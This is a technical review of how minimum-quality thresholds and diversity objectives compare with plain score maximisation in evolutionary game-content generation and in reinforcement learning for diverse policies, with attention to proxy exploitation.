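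The main weakness was that players made mistakes. One scene passed the test for running because the restricted player walked forward at once and died when a flying turtle landed on it. A person could wait for the turtle to land and finish the scene without running. The program didn't always play a scene the same way, so Khalifa and colleagues re-evaluated each scene over the generations and kept its lowest test score. Even so, this scene was still the best at the end of its run.

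One suggestion is to play each scene several times and count the best attempt, which takes more computing time. If a limited player loses an easy scene by mistake one time in ten, independently on each attempt, it loses five attempts in a row once in 100,000. But each run of the search generated 100,000 scenes and selected for exactly this outcome. Repetition also doesn't help when the player makes the same mistake every time.

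Shared errors have the opposite effect here from their effect in an ordinary gate. If both players make the same mistake, both lose, and the scene fails the test. Players with very similar weaknesses may therefore reject some good scenes, but they are less likely to accept a bad one. A bad scene can pass when only the limited player makes a mistake, so it helps to give both players the same planning program, as Khalifa and colleagues did.

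They also tried giving the program that played the game a false simulation instead of limiting its actions. The program plans by simulating the game, and in one version the simulation showed Mario dying whenever he used a certain skill, such as stomping on an enemy. The program therefore avoided that skill if it could find another way through. This made it possible to test for skills that are hard to remove from a player. Four of the six resulting scenes were impossible to complete without the intended skill, and the other two had alternative solutions that the program did not find.

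Both versions test whether a scene requires a skill, but they don't measure whether the scene is enjoyable. In all five runs with the player that could not see enemies, the search for simplicity led to nearly the same scene, and only the type or position of the enemies varied.

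## Evolutionary experiments with game levels and other designs

The search for *Mario* scenes still maximised simplicity among the scenes that passed. Other researchers in evolutionary computation have dropped quality as a goal. Their programs select designs for being different, and use quality only as a requirement, if at all.

### Selecting for difference

An evolutionary search keeps altering its best candidates, so a misleading score can trap it. Suppose a robot must cross a maze and scores higher the closer it ends up to the exit. If one path leads to a dead end near the exit and the true route starts in the opposite direction, robots that enter the dead end outscore robots that set out on the true route. The search then breeds more of the robots that get stuck. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this *deception* and argue that the usual remedies leave the real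 problem, the objective itself, in place.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from earlier behaviour. The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the positions along a robot's path. The novelty of a candidate *x* is then its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (distance to nearest neighbour + … + distance to *k*th nearest neighbour).

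The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were novel when they first appeared. With *k* set to 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 has a novelty of 2, while one with neighbours at 10, 11 and 12 has a novelty of 11. Robots that go to the dead end soon get low novelty scores, because the archive fills up with earlier robots that went there.

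Lehman and Stanley tried this on two deceptive robot tasks, one of them a maze. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) reports that novelty search found good solutions faster and more consistently than selection by score.

Deception is a different fault from proxy exploitation, though. Distance to the exit misleads the search along the way, but a robot that reaches the exit has succeeded. When a search exploits a proxy, the highest scores don't reflect success. The maze result therefore shows that a search can do better without a score to follow, but provides little evidence about whether using a bad score as a pass mark does less harm than maximising it.

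### Five robots and one charging station

Gomes and colleagues tested novelty search on simulated robot swarms, in a task that shows both its strengths and its weaknesses. Five robots share a charging station that holds one robot at a time. Each robot starts with 1,000 units of energy, uses 5 to 10 units a second depending on its speed, and regains 100 units a second at the station. The share of robots still alive at the end makes up 90% of the score, and the robots' average energy over the whole simulation makes up the other 10%. The researchers added the energy part because only about 1% of random controllers kept even one robot alive to the end in any of ten trials, so survival alone would have scored nearly all of them zero and given the search little guidance.

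They ran each method 30 times. Selection by score came close to the maximum in ten runs, but in another ten it never found a controller that reliably kept even one robot alive. In some of the failed runs, one robot occupied the station until the end and the other four died. In others, all five stayed almost still until their batteries ran out. The term that the researchers had added to guide the search helped cause this second kind of failure. Moving slowly makes the energy last longer and so raises the score a little, but a robot that hardly moves is unlikely to find the station.

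Novelty search avoided these traps when the description of behaviour contained only the number of survivors and the average energy. Its best controllers consistently kept four or five robots alive. When the researchers added the robots' average speed and average distance from the station to the description, the results became significantly worse. It is much easier to vary how fast robots move and where they go than to keep them alive, so the search mostly explored new ways for nearly all of them to die. This illustrates the displacement argument, because novelty was the only thing being maximised and the search raised it in the easiest way available.

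On an easier task, in which the robots only had to gather in one place, novelty search matched selection by score and found solutions that selection by score hardly explored. In some of these solutions, the robots first travelled to the walls, which spread them out and lowered the score before they gathered. Selection by score placed 0.3% of its candidates in the two regions of behaviour where robots spread out most, compared with 5.4% for novelty search.

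### Minimal criteria and a rising pass mark

One way to avoid worthless novelty is to let only acceptable candidates reproduce. *Revising the Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) took this idea from biology, where all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria, survival and reproduction, but in many different ways. In *minimal-criteria novelty search*, candidates that fail the criteria have no offspring, and novelty determines which of the others reproduce. Gomes and colleagues report that in two maze tasks this method found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or selection by score.

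Lehman and Stanley recognised three drawbacks of the method. A criterion can exclude designs that would have led to good ones. If nothing in the first population passes, the search amounts to random sampling, so the designer may have to start from a candidate evolved specially to pass. If the criterion is very strict, most changes to a passing candidate make it fail, which wastes evaluations.

The progressive version by Gomes and colleagues starts with a mark that everything passes and raises it as the population improves. If *m* is the old mark and *v* is the median score of the current population, then

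new mark = *m* + 0.25 × (*v* − *m*) if *v* is above *m*, and *m* otherwise.

With a median that stays at 0.4, the mark goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.175 and then to 0.23. The mark never falls. Candidates at or above it get their novelty as their selection score, and the rest get 0. Instead of fixing the mark in advance, the designer has to choose the percentile and the speed of adjustment. Gomes and colleagues tried three percentiles before settling on the median.

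In the charging task, the progressive mark largely offset the harm caused by the two extra numbers. Swarms scored significantly higher than with plain novelty search and still showed the same broad range of behaviour. The mark made little difference with the simpler description, where plain novelty search already did well.

However, the repair did not depend on a pass mark. Gomes and colleagues also tested a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% score. When the description had the extra numbers, this sum also beat plain novelty search, without narrowing the range of behaviour. The experiment shows that selection has to take quality into account in some way, but not that a threshold is the better way to do it.

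Raising the pass mark step by step also loses some of the protection of a fixed mark, because it brings the search closer to maximisation. This did no harm with the charging robots, because the researchers wanted survival itself, but it could do harm if the measure were a flawed proxy for a puzzle's quality.

Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, provide a better test, because they judged the results by a measure that had not guided the search. They evolved populations of 200 predators and 200 prey together in a small arena. During evolution, each animal faced ten opponents from its own run. Afterwards, the researchers tested the best ones against the best opponents from every run of every method.

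The table shows the results, averaged over 30 runs. Coverage measures how evenly a method explored the kinds of behaviour in which reasonably good solutions exist. The pass mark was the median score of each generation.

| Selection rule | Predators' capture rate | Prey's escape rate | Predators' coverage | Prey's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Novelty only | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
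| Novelty above the pass mark | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The pass mark kept most of the variety of pure novelty search and lost little quality. With selection by score, 23 of 30 runs settled on one kind of predator, which avoids the walls until it sees the prey and then chases it at full speed. The novelty methods also produced good predators that wait beside a wall and rush at passing prey. But in this experiment a predator that catches more prey is a better predator, so the score is nearly the same as true quality and there was very little error for a pass mark to protect against.

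### Furnishing a house

Designs for people to use or enjoy are harder to score. *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2020) presents SimSim, a simplified version of *The Sims*, a game in which players furnish houses for simulated people. The program furnishes one room of seven by seven tiles with objects from a list of 70. One simulated person lives there for 100 time steps and uses the furniture to satisfy six needs: hunger, energy, hygiene, bladder, fun and company. The room's fitness is the sum of the final levels of the six needs, divided by 60. If hunger or energy runs out, the person dies and the room scores 0.

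The researchers compared novelty search at three minimum fitness levels with a *hill climber*, which changes one room at a time and keeps any change that raises the fitness. They ran each method 20 times. Each run began with a room containing a toilet, a bed and a fridge, and examined 100,000 rooms.

| Method | Novel houses found | Average fitness of final population | Best fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
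| Novelty search, no minimum | 181 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
| Novelty search, minimum 0.1 | 63 | 0.139 | 0.57 |
| Novelty search, minimum 0.2 | 62 | 0.162 | 0.57 |
| Hill climber | One per run | – | 0.63 |

The search with a minimum fitness of 0.1 archived about a third as many houses as the search without one, but it may not have lost any useful variety. Without a minimum, the search archived any house that was different enough, including houses in which the person would die. That search's final population had an average fitness of 0.033, and no house scores below 0, so at most a third of the population could have reached 0.1. If the archive was like the population, at most 60 of its 181 houses would have passed, about as many as the search with the minimum found. Charity and colleagues don't report the actual number.

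Doubling the mark from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changed the number of houses or the best fitness. At the higher mark, the population's average fitness was below 0.2, so some members were still failing. Most changes to a room are random, and many remove something the person needs.

In half of the final optimised houses, a coffee maker had replaced the bed, because it restored more energy than sleep and also reduced hunger. In a quarter of them, a bidet had replaced the toilet, because it served the same purpose and was more fun. Charity and colleagues say this usefully reveals an imbalance in the game, and suggest making the coffee maker weaker. A person judging the houses would probably object to the missing bed, but the fitness measure does not account for this. Setting a minimum fitness would not help, because a house with a coffee maker instead of a bed passes any mark that the same house would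 pass with the bed. The novelty searches used a wider range of furniture than the hill climber only because they rewarded difference.

### Two populations

Minimal-criteria novelty search discards failing designs, which is wasteful when most designs fail. FI-2Pop (feasible-infeasible two-population), a genetic algorithm that Kimbrough and colleagues published in 2008, is a widely used alternative in game generation. It keeps failing designs in a separate population that evolves towards passing.

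1. The program generates designs at random and checks each against every requirement.
2. It puts the designs that meet them all in a feasible population and the others in an infeasible one.
3. It selects parents within each population. Feasible designs compete on quality, and infeasible designs compete on how few requirements they break.
4. The parents in each population produce offspring by combining and altering their designs.
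5. The program checks each offspring and puts it in the population where it belongs, whatever its parents were.
6. If a population has grown too large, the program removes its weakest members, and then returns to step 3.

A failing level never competes with a passing one, so a high quality score can't make up for a broken requirement. Keeping a separate population of failing levels can also help the search reach good levels that are hard to reach through passing ones alone. For example, moving a key in a dungeon might require removing it in one step and placing it elsewhere in the next, which leaves the level unplayable in between. A search that allows only passing levels would have to make both changes at once. Among passing levels, however, ordinary FI-2Pop still maximises quality, so it offers no protection against a flawed quality score.

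Keeping two populations does not always help, even when the requirements are exact. *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments* (Yiu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared FI-2Pop with a simpler method that subtracts one point for each broken rule. The task was to make a map from tiles that fit together only in certain ways, with a longest path of exactly the required length. A third method did best. It used WaveFunctionCollapse, an algorithm that fills a map one tile at a time and, after each choice, rules out any tile that would clash with its neighbours, so evolution only had to find a good sequence of choices.

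| Required path length | Points off for broken rules | FI-2Pop | Evolved choices for WaveFunctionCollapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| 40 | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| 50 | 65% | 49% | 97% |
| 60 | 16% | 8% | 84% |
| 70 | 1% | 0% | 35% |

The figures are the share of runs that produced a valid map with the right path. FI-2Pop compared best with the penalty method when the path was short, and fell behind as the task became harder. Yiu and colleagues suggest that FI-2Pop may have been at a disadvantage because it had to split the total population of 48 in two. Both methods trailed the one that obeys the tile rules during construction by a much larger margin. When a requirement is exact and local, building it into the generator works better than testing for it afterwards.

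Another weakness of FI-2Pop on tasks like this one is that its infeasible population selects only for breaking fewer rules, so the designs that enter the feasible population may not be good. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022) changed this selection rule in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*. They generated ships for the building game *Space Engineers*. A ship's blocks must not overlap, and it must have parts such as a cockpit and thrusters. They trained a neural network to predict how well an infeasible ship's feasible offspring would score, adjusted for the chance that its offspring would be infeasible too. Selecting infeasible ships by this prediction raised the best fitness from 2.89 to 2.97 and the average from 2.79 to 2.86, over 20 runs of 50 generations.

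The improvement is small, and how much it matters depends on the fitness measure. Gallotta and colleagues calculated four ratios for each ship, such as length to width, and rewarded values common among ships that players had built and shared. A ship can match all four ratios and still be ugly. The researchers considered the new ships more complex, but nobody else rated them.

### Variety among the designs that pass

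FI-2Pop becomes a search for variety if novelty replaces quality in the feasible population. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius introduced this combination in 2013 as *feasible-infeasible novelty search*. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, used it to draw small spaceships for arcade games, on a grid of 49 by 49 pixels. A ship passes if it is in one piece and takes up at least half of the grid's width and half of its height. The program gives each failing ship a score for how close it comes to passing,

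closeness = 1 − (width shortfall + height shortfall + share of disconnected pixels)/3,

where a shortfall is the missing fraction of the required size. A tall ship that is only 12 pixels wide, with 10% of its pixels disconnected, has a width shortfall of about 0.51 and a closeness of about 0.80. Passing ships gain nothing from being larger, and compete only on their average distance to their nearest neighbours.

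Liapis and colleagues also changed the measure of distance during the search. After each round, they trained a neural network called an autoencoder to compress the ships found so far into a few numbers and reconstruct them from those numbers. The next round used these numbers to measure distance. The aim was to correct bias in the search, because any fixed measure favours some kinds of difference over others. A changing measure may also be harder to exploit, since a trick that counts as novel in one round might not in the next. But the network learns whatever varies most among the ships it is trained on, so if trivial differences dominate one round, the next measure may give them too much weight.

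*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) also removed the measure of difference. Mazes and the agents that navigate them evolve together, and each only has to meet a minimal criterion, with no archive and no description of behaviour. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes, and the mazes grew more complex over time. Of these experiments, this is the most direct answer to the displacement argument, because the search has no quality or diversity score to exploit. It relies on a requirement that a program can check exactly, which is whether an agent gets through a maze.

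MAP-Elites keeps quality as a goal, but only among similar designs. The designer chooses two or more features, such as a ship's proportions, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. Each cell keeps its best design. The program repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters a copy of its design and assigns the copy to the cell that matches its features. The copy stays if that cell is empty or if it is better than the design already there. The constrained version, introduced in 2018 for bullet patterns in shooting games, combines this grid with the two populations of FI-2Pop.

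Gallotta and colleagues also tested constrained MAP-Elites on their *Space Engineers* ships, using a 32-by-32 grid. At most half of the 1,024 cells could ever hold a ship.

| Method | Best fitness | Average fitness | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI-2Pop | 2.89 | 2.79 | – |
| Constrained MAP-Elites | 2.58 | 1.29 | about 63 |
| The same, choosing the highest-scoring cells and using predicted fitness | 2.80 | 1.88 | about 44 |
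| The same, switching between selection rules during the run | 2.75 | 1.38 | about 61 |

The average fitness under MAP-Elites is less than half of what FI-2Pop achieved, but this is not good evidence that the ships are worse. The grid's cells represent different proportions, and the fitness measure rewards common ones, so most cells can hold only ships that lose points for their shape. The grid is meant to provide this variety, and an unusual shape lowers the proxy score whether or not players would like it.

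MAP-Elites limits how far an exploit can spread. In an ordinary search, a worthless level that outscores every genuine one can take over the whole population. In a MAP-Elites grid, it can win only the cells that match its features. The worthless puzzle with 10,000 patterns in its corner would fill a single cell if the features ignored decoration. But the same flawed quality measure still decides which design wins each cell, so a trick that works whatever the features are can win every cell and produce an archive of varied exploits.

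### Twelve problems and three ways to search

Most of these studies used one game and one set of requirements, so their results are hard to compare. Khalifa and colleagues' Procedural Content Generation Benchmark provides a broader comparison. In the benchmark, a design is feasible when its quality value reaches 1. The requirements range from connected dungeon rooms to letter sequences that contain one short word and one long one. A Sokoban level of five by five tiles must take a program at least ten moves to solve.

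The researchers tested three methods, each producing 100 designs per generation for 200 generations. Random search generates new designs and keeps the best 100 so far. The evolution strategy alters its current 100 designs and keeps the best 100 of the old and new together. The genetic algorithm also combines pairs of designs and carries over only its ten best unchanged. Each method ran ten times on each problem with each of three fitness functions, for 360 runs in total. The first function rewards quality alone, the second adds the match with the designer's request, and the third is the staged function described earlier, which adds diversity last.

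The genetic algorithm ended with at least one feasible design in 224 runs, the evolution strategy in 191 and random search in 32. When the evolution strategy succeeded, it usually had more feasible designs in its final population, because it never replaces a passing design with a failing one. This also makes it prone to near-copies. In four of the problems, the evolution strategy ended with few or no unique designs under the two functions that ignore diversity, while random search had many and the genetic algorithm fell in between.

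Rewarding diversity after the pass mark helped more in some problems than in others. With the third function, the genetic algorithm kept at least one unique design in every run of every problem, but in three problems it never kept more than one. The number of feasible designs fell slightly in a dungeon problem, though Khalifa and colleagues think this may be chance. Adding the later goals sometimes helped the search find better solutions faster.

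Feasible and unique designs are counted separately, so a design can count as unique without being playable. Many of the unique designs from random search are unplayable. In a block-building problem, a letter game and a bullet-pattern problem, random search produced more unique designs than either evolutionary method, even when those methods were rewarded for diversity. As in SimSim, a count of different designs is of little use unless it excludes the failures.

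The requirements also differ greatly in how much they rule out. One problem is to generate the rules of a new arcade game that meets seven criteria, including that players can win and lose and that programs of different ability get different results. Random search filled its final population with passing games. It examined about 20,000 candidates per run, so it could do this if only one random set of rules in 200 passed. It is much more likely that the criteria are too weak to pick out playable and interesting games than that such games are surprisingly common among random rules. At the other extreme, no method produced a feasible level for *Lode Runner*, a platform game with large levels.

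Rajesh, Khalifa and Togelius (2026), in *Evolutionary Wave Function Collapse*, used the benchmark's evaluation functions to evolve examples of four by four tiles. WaveFunctionCollapse expanded each example into a full level by imitating its local patterns. For mazes of eight by eight tiles, evolution reached high scores within about 40 generations, and its mazes had longer paths and fewer disconnected areas than those from random search.

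Dungeons in the style of *The Legend of Zelda* were harder to generate. Each needs exactly one player, one key and one door. Playability makes up 30% of the fitness and is 0 unless all three counts are right. The other 70% rewards levels for getting close to the right counts, so the search had some guidance below the pass mark. Even so, progress stopped after about 30 generations, and many of the resulting levels still broke a requirement. If an example contains a key, the algorithm repeats it wherever the surrounding pattern fits, and no local pattern can limit a level to one key. Yiu and colleagues had used WaveFunctionCollapse to enforce rules between neighbouring tiles, which it does well, but this task required a rule about the whole level.

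Chance adds to the difficulty because the same small example can produce different levels, and Rajesh and colleagues scored each example on a single level. An example may therefore score highly by luck and may produce a failure next time. They suggest generating several levels from each example before scoring it. For a finished game, a designer could test every level and keep those that pass.

### Why playability is a favourable case

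In nearly all of these experiments, a program can check the requirement, and a positive result is almost always correct. If a solver finds a way through a level, the level can be completed under the rules of the simulation. The solver can still miss solutions, as with Sokoban, but people can correct this. *Baba is Y'all* (Charity, Khalifa and Togelius, 2020) describes a website where people build levels for *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The website's solver stops after 10,000 search steps, but the website also accepts a level that a person has solved.

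Errors of this kind make a gate too strict, but a search can't exploit them. It can't produce an unsolvable level that the solver solves unless it finds a fault in the simulation. The evidence that pass marks work well for playability is consistent with theory, because the designs that pass have the property being tested.

Even playability is less exact when the players are people, because the search program that tests *Super Mario Bros.* levels in the benchmark may time a jump more precisely than most people can. A generator that solved this problem would produce levels that the program can finish, with 15 enemies standing on the ground and a mix of tiles like the original game's, but those levels could still be tedious.

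A test for fun would err in the other direction, by passing some bad levels. If it passed one bad level in 1,000, then 20,000 random candidates would include about 20 such mistakes, and a designer who only filtered the candidates could perhaps find and remove these by hand. Evolution, however, uses passing levels as parents. If enjoyable levels are rare and break easily when altered, while bad levels that pass still pass after most changes, the descendants of one mistake could fill the population. Selecting for novelty would only make those descendants look different from one another.

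## Diverse play above a minimum return

Unlike whether a level has a solution, an agent's success at walking or playing a game is a matter of degree. Researchers usually measure it by the agent's *return*, the total or average reward it collects. Reinforcement learning normally searches for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest return. Several research groups have instead trained sets of policies that differ from one another but each achieve at least a required share of the highest return.

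### A share of the best return

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, set the problem as

maximise the diversity of the set, provided that every policy has value ≥ α × *v**,

where a policy's value is its average reward, *v** is the value of the best policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, each policy may give up 10% of the best value in order to be different. Their program trains the first policy on the task reward alone and takes its value as *v**. It then adds policies one at a time, making each as different as it can from the earlier ones.

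A year later, *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) introduced DOMiNO, which has the same requirement but trains all the policies together. The policies share one neural network, which takes the policy's number as an extra input. The first policy still pursues only the task reward, and its value provides a running estimate of *v**.

Each policy must meet the minimum return on average across its episodes. Its good episodes can make up for its bad ones, but not for another policy's failure to meet the minimum.

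To compare policies, the designer describes each moment by a list of features, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and averages them over a policy's behaviour. In DOMiNO, a policy is diverse if its averages lie far from those of the most similar other policy. The reward for a single moment is

diversity reward = φ · (ψ − ψ′),

where φ is the list of features at that moment, ψ is the policy's averages and ψ′ is the averages of its nearest neighbour. The dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up the results. Suppose the features are the heights of a walker's left and right feet. If a policy averages (0.4, 0) and its nearest neighbour (0.1, 0.1), the difference is (0.3, −0.1). A moment with the left foot at height 1 and the right foot on the ground then earns 0.3, while the reverse costs 0.1. Training therefore pushes the policy to raise its left foot more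 and its right foot less.

A second version of DOMiNO multiplies this reward by 1 − (*ℓ*/*ℓ*₀)³, where *ℓ* is the distance to the nearest neighbour and *ℓ*₀ is the designer's target distance. In the example *ℓ* is about 0.32, so with a target of 0.5 the factor is 0.75. The factor is zero at the target and negative beyond it, which pulls the policies back together and removes the incentive for extreme differences. But Zahavy and colleagues point out that policies at the target distance can concentrate on the task reward again, so optimisation may return to the original measure.

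Each policy trains on a weighted mix of the two rewards, and a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weights during training.

### Standing on one leg

The 2021 experiments set α to 0.9 and used simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. A two-legged walker rewarded for standing learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, with its legs spread, and while stamping. All but one of the walker policies met the 90% mark. A simulated dog learned several ways of standing on three feet when given a diversity reward, but always kept all four on the ground without it.

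The variety was less impressive in simpler tasks, where one policy would move clockwise and the next would make the same movement anticlockwise. Zahavy and colleagues judged diversity only by looking at the behaviour, because the field has no agreed measure of it.

In the DOMiNO experiments, lowering α produced more diverse sets of policies, because more policies then met the minimum return. The average return depended on α and hardly at all on the number of policies in the set. This suggests that the policies' returns were about as low as the constraint allowed, as expected when only diversity is left to maximise.

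Fixed weights on the two rewards worked badly. As the weight changed, the results jumped from diverse policies with poor returns to good policies with little diversity, with almost nothing in between. An existing method called SMERL adds a diversity reward of fixed weight only when a policy's return is above a set minimum. With the right weight it matched DOMiNO's best sets, but other weights often gave worse ones. Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge that maximising diversity is not a convex problem, so the theory behind their method doesn't guarantee it will work.

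They also tested whether the variety was useful. After training ten policies, they altered the walker or its surroundings, for instance by disabling two joints at intervals. Each policy tried the altered task ten times, and the best one then ran 40 more times. Under large changes, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy trained only on the task reward. Because the altered tasks weren't used in training, this is better evidence of usefulness than a diversity score. But the test still measures success by the same kind of reward, so it can't reveal a fault in that reward.

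### One total or several

A policy's total return may not show which part of a task it does badly. Suppose the best policy earns 80 points for reaching a target, 10 for moving safely and 10 for good posture. At α = 0.9 the pass mark is 90, so another policy could earn no points for safety and still pass.

*Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) therefore gave each group of rewards its own α. A four-legged robot had to reach a target behind a box while keeping at least 90% of the best value for the task, 80% for smooth and safe movement, and 70% for style, which included facing the target. In simulation, some policies jumped onto the box and others walked around it. When the researchers set a small desired distance between policies, every policy took the shortest route, over the box. Policies transferred to a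 real robot also went over the box or passed it on either side.

The pass marks were not fully independent. Strict requirements for the task and for safe movement kept the style score well above its pass mark, so loosening the style requirement had less effect than you would expect from the number.

### A moving pass mark

The best return is usually unknown when training starts, so α applies to an estimate that changes as the policies improve. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, found that training depends heavily on how fast this estimate rises. If it rises too fast, the policies must pursue the task reward before they have found different ways to earn it. If it rises too slowly, they learn the task inefficiently.

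DOMiNO's estimate can also fall, because the policy that sets it sometimes gets worse during training. Braun and colleagues instead used the highest value that any policy in the set had reached so far, which never falls. Without this change, both return and diversity were lower in their robot tasks. Results also got worse when they started the estimate at the highest value from earlier data, apparently because a low initial mark leaves room to explore.

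Even when the pass mark worked properly, DOMiNO's policies for pressing a button with a robot arm often all used the same part of the arm. Small random changes to one way of pressing rarely lead to another, because the attempts in between miss the button or cause a collision. Braun and colleagues first searched over whole movements, then trained policies on the varied examples they found. Across four tasks, their sets of policies were about 1.5 times as diverse as those of the strongest rival method, with similar returns.

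### Diversity as the requirement

*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with the opposite arrangement, in which the program maximises return as long as the policies differ by at least a set amount. This suits tasks with several equally good solutions that lie far apart. In one of the paper's tests, an agent starts in the middle of a square and can go to any of four landmarks. A search that starts from one solution and makes small changes will miss the other three, because stopping between landmarks earns less.

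DGPO's second stage is closer to DOMiNO. Once the return reaches a fixed target, DGPO maximises diversity while keeping the return at or above that target. In practice, policies that are too similar earn reward only for being different. When they differ enough, they earn only the task reward until they reach the target, and then they earn both.

DGPO found all four landmarks. RSPO, an earlier method that trains its policies one after another, also found all four but took 1.7 times as long. In the video game *Pong*, one DGPO policy waited for the ball with its paddle at the bottom of the screen and another waited at the top. In a small *StarCraft II* battle, one policy attacked head-on. The other two alternated between attacking and moving, with one drifting up the map and the other down. The difference between the last two may matter little to a player.

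If a diversity requirement applies to an average, a set of policies can meet it even when some of them behave alike. DGPO instead compares each policy with the one most similar to it. Chen and colleagues also tried measuring how far policies differ from the average of the set, on a task with three policies but only two best solutions. One unusual policy raised the measure enough to meet the requirement, so training stopped making the other two different even though they behaved alike.

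### When the reward has an exploit

The two ways of setting a minimum return differ most when the reward is flawed. Suppose an exploit earns 100 and honest play earns at most 60. With α at 0.9, the pass mark is 90, so every honest policy fails and maximising diversity produces many versions of the exploit. A fixed pass mark of 50 admits both kinds of policy.

| Pass mark | If the exploit earns 100 | If the exploit earns 1,000 |
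|---|---|---|
| 90% of the best return | 90, exploits only | 900, exploits only |
| 50% of the best return | 50, both kinds | 500, exploits only |
| Fixed at 50 | 50, both kinds | 50, both kinds |

A lower α helps only if the designer guesses how much the exploit earns. A fixed mark doesn't require that guess, but the designer has to know how much play without the exploit can earn, perhaps from watching people play.

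The search may not choose an honest policy even if the mark admits one. With a mark of 50, an honest policy that can earn 60 can give up only 10 points to vary its behaviour. A policy that has learned the exploit can use it in half of its episodes, average 50, and do anything in the other half. Maximising diversity under an average constraint therefore favours the exploit even when the mark is fixed. Requiring every episode to reach 50 would remove this advantage, though an exploit with many variations could still score higher on diversity.

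DOMiNO with its original estimate is vulnerable to the exploit if its first policy finds it. Under Braun and colleagues' rule, any policy in the set can raise the pass mark for all of them by consistently earning the exploit's return. The mark then stays high even if that policy later stops using the exploit. The rule makes training more stable when the reward is sound, but it can do more harm than the original estimate when the reward is flawed.

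Relative marks have practical advantages. The designer can use the same α for standing and walking without knowing what returns are possible in either task. If returns are positive, the best policy can always reach a relative mark, whereas a fixed mark may be out of reach, which turns training into maximisation. If returns are negative, no policy can reach the relative mark. For example, when the best possible return is −30, 90% of it is −27, which is higher than any policy can achieve. DGPO's fixed target of −37 for one of its landmark tasks doesn't have this problem.

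A flawed reward can also discourage the task. When Braun and colleagues greatly increased the penalty for collisions in the button task, DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the button and earned almost nothing. If the policy that sets the mark also avoids the button, 90% of its return is close to zero too, so the requirement is very easy to meet. Braun and colleagues' own method still pressed the button because it began with examples of successful presses.

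The exploit that earns 100 is a made-up example. Most of the experiments with walkers, robots and landmarks used rewards that largely matched what the researchers wanted. They provide good evidence that a policy can give up a little return for variety, but hardly any about whether doing so reduces proxy exploitation.

### A team of chess players

Chess has a reliable reward because the aim is to win. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of ten players based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They did not require a minimum playing strength. One player was trained only to win, and the other nine were trained on a fixed mix of the game result and DOMiNO's diversity reward with a target distance. The features used to measure diversity were where each player's pieces stood on average and how long it kept the right to castle.

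The players developed different habits. One often moved the pawn in front of its king's knight so that a bishop could take its place, and another castled late and sometimes on the queen's side. The players agreed more when they searched longer. Over 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each player ran 400 search simulations per move, as in training, and 1.65 when each ran 100,000.

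The researchers tested the team on puzzles that are hard for computers. In a small training set-up, ordinary AlphaZero solved about 12% of one set and 4% of another. When it could practise from the puzzle positions without seeing the answers, it solved 76% and 96%, which suggests that it had struggled mainly because the positions were unfamiliar. Without such practice, the team significantly outperformed AlphaZero across five sets of puzzles.

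Counting a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solves it would overstate the team's ability, since picking that player requires already knowing the answer. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also chose a player from the search results alone. Their usual rule resembles a pass mark in that it accepts every player whose estimate of its own position is within a small gap of the highest, then picks the accepted player with the lowest estimate. This is meant to avoid overestimation, since the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high. The gap was usually so small that the rule behaved much like taking the highest estimate, though it seemed to help when the search results were uncertain.

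In matches, the team's best player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, an expected score of about 54%. Different players were better in different openings, and choosing among them raised the advantage to 50 points, or about 57%. AlphaZero and the team had trained on the same number of games, but the researchers could train the full-sized team only once. A group of ordinary AlphaZero players from separate training runs also solved more puzzles than a single player, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on rewarding diversity.

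### Winning and margin in Go

The rules of Go set a pass mark, which is to score more points than the opponent. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presents KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself. Its reward for the result is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of the margin.

A program with only this reward gets no more for a large win than for a narrow one. If one move wins by 20 points with a probability of 98% and another wins by half a point with a probability of 99%, it should play the second. Go players call a move slack if it needlessly gives up points, and a program that is well ahead can play such moves without reducing its reward. This follows from the reward and doesn't show how often programs play slack moves.

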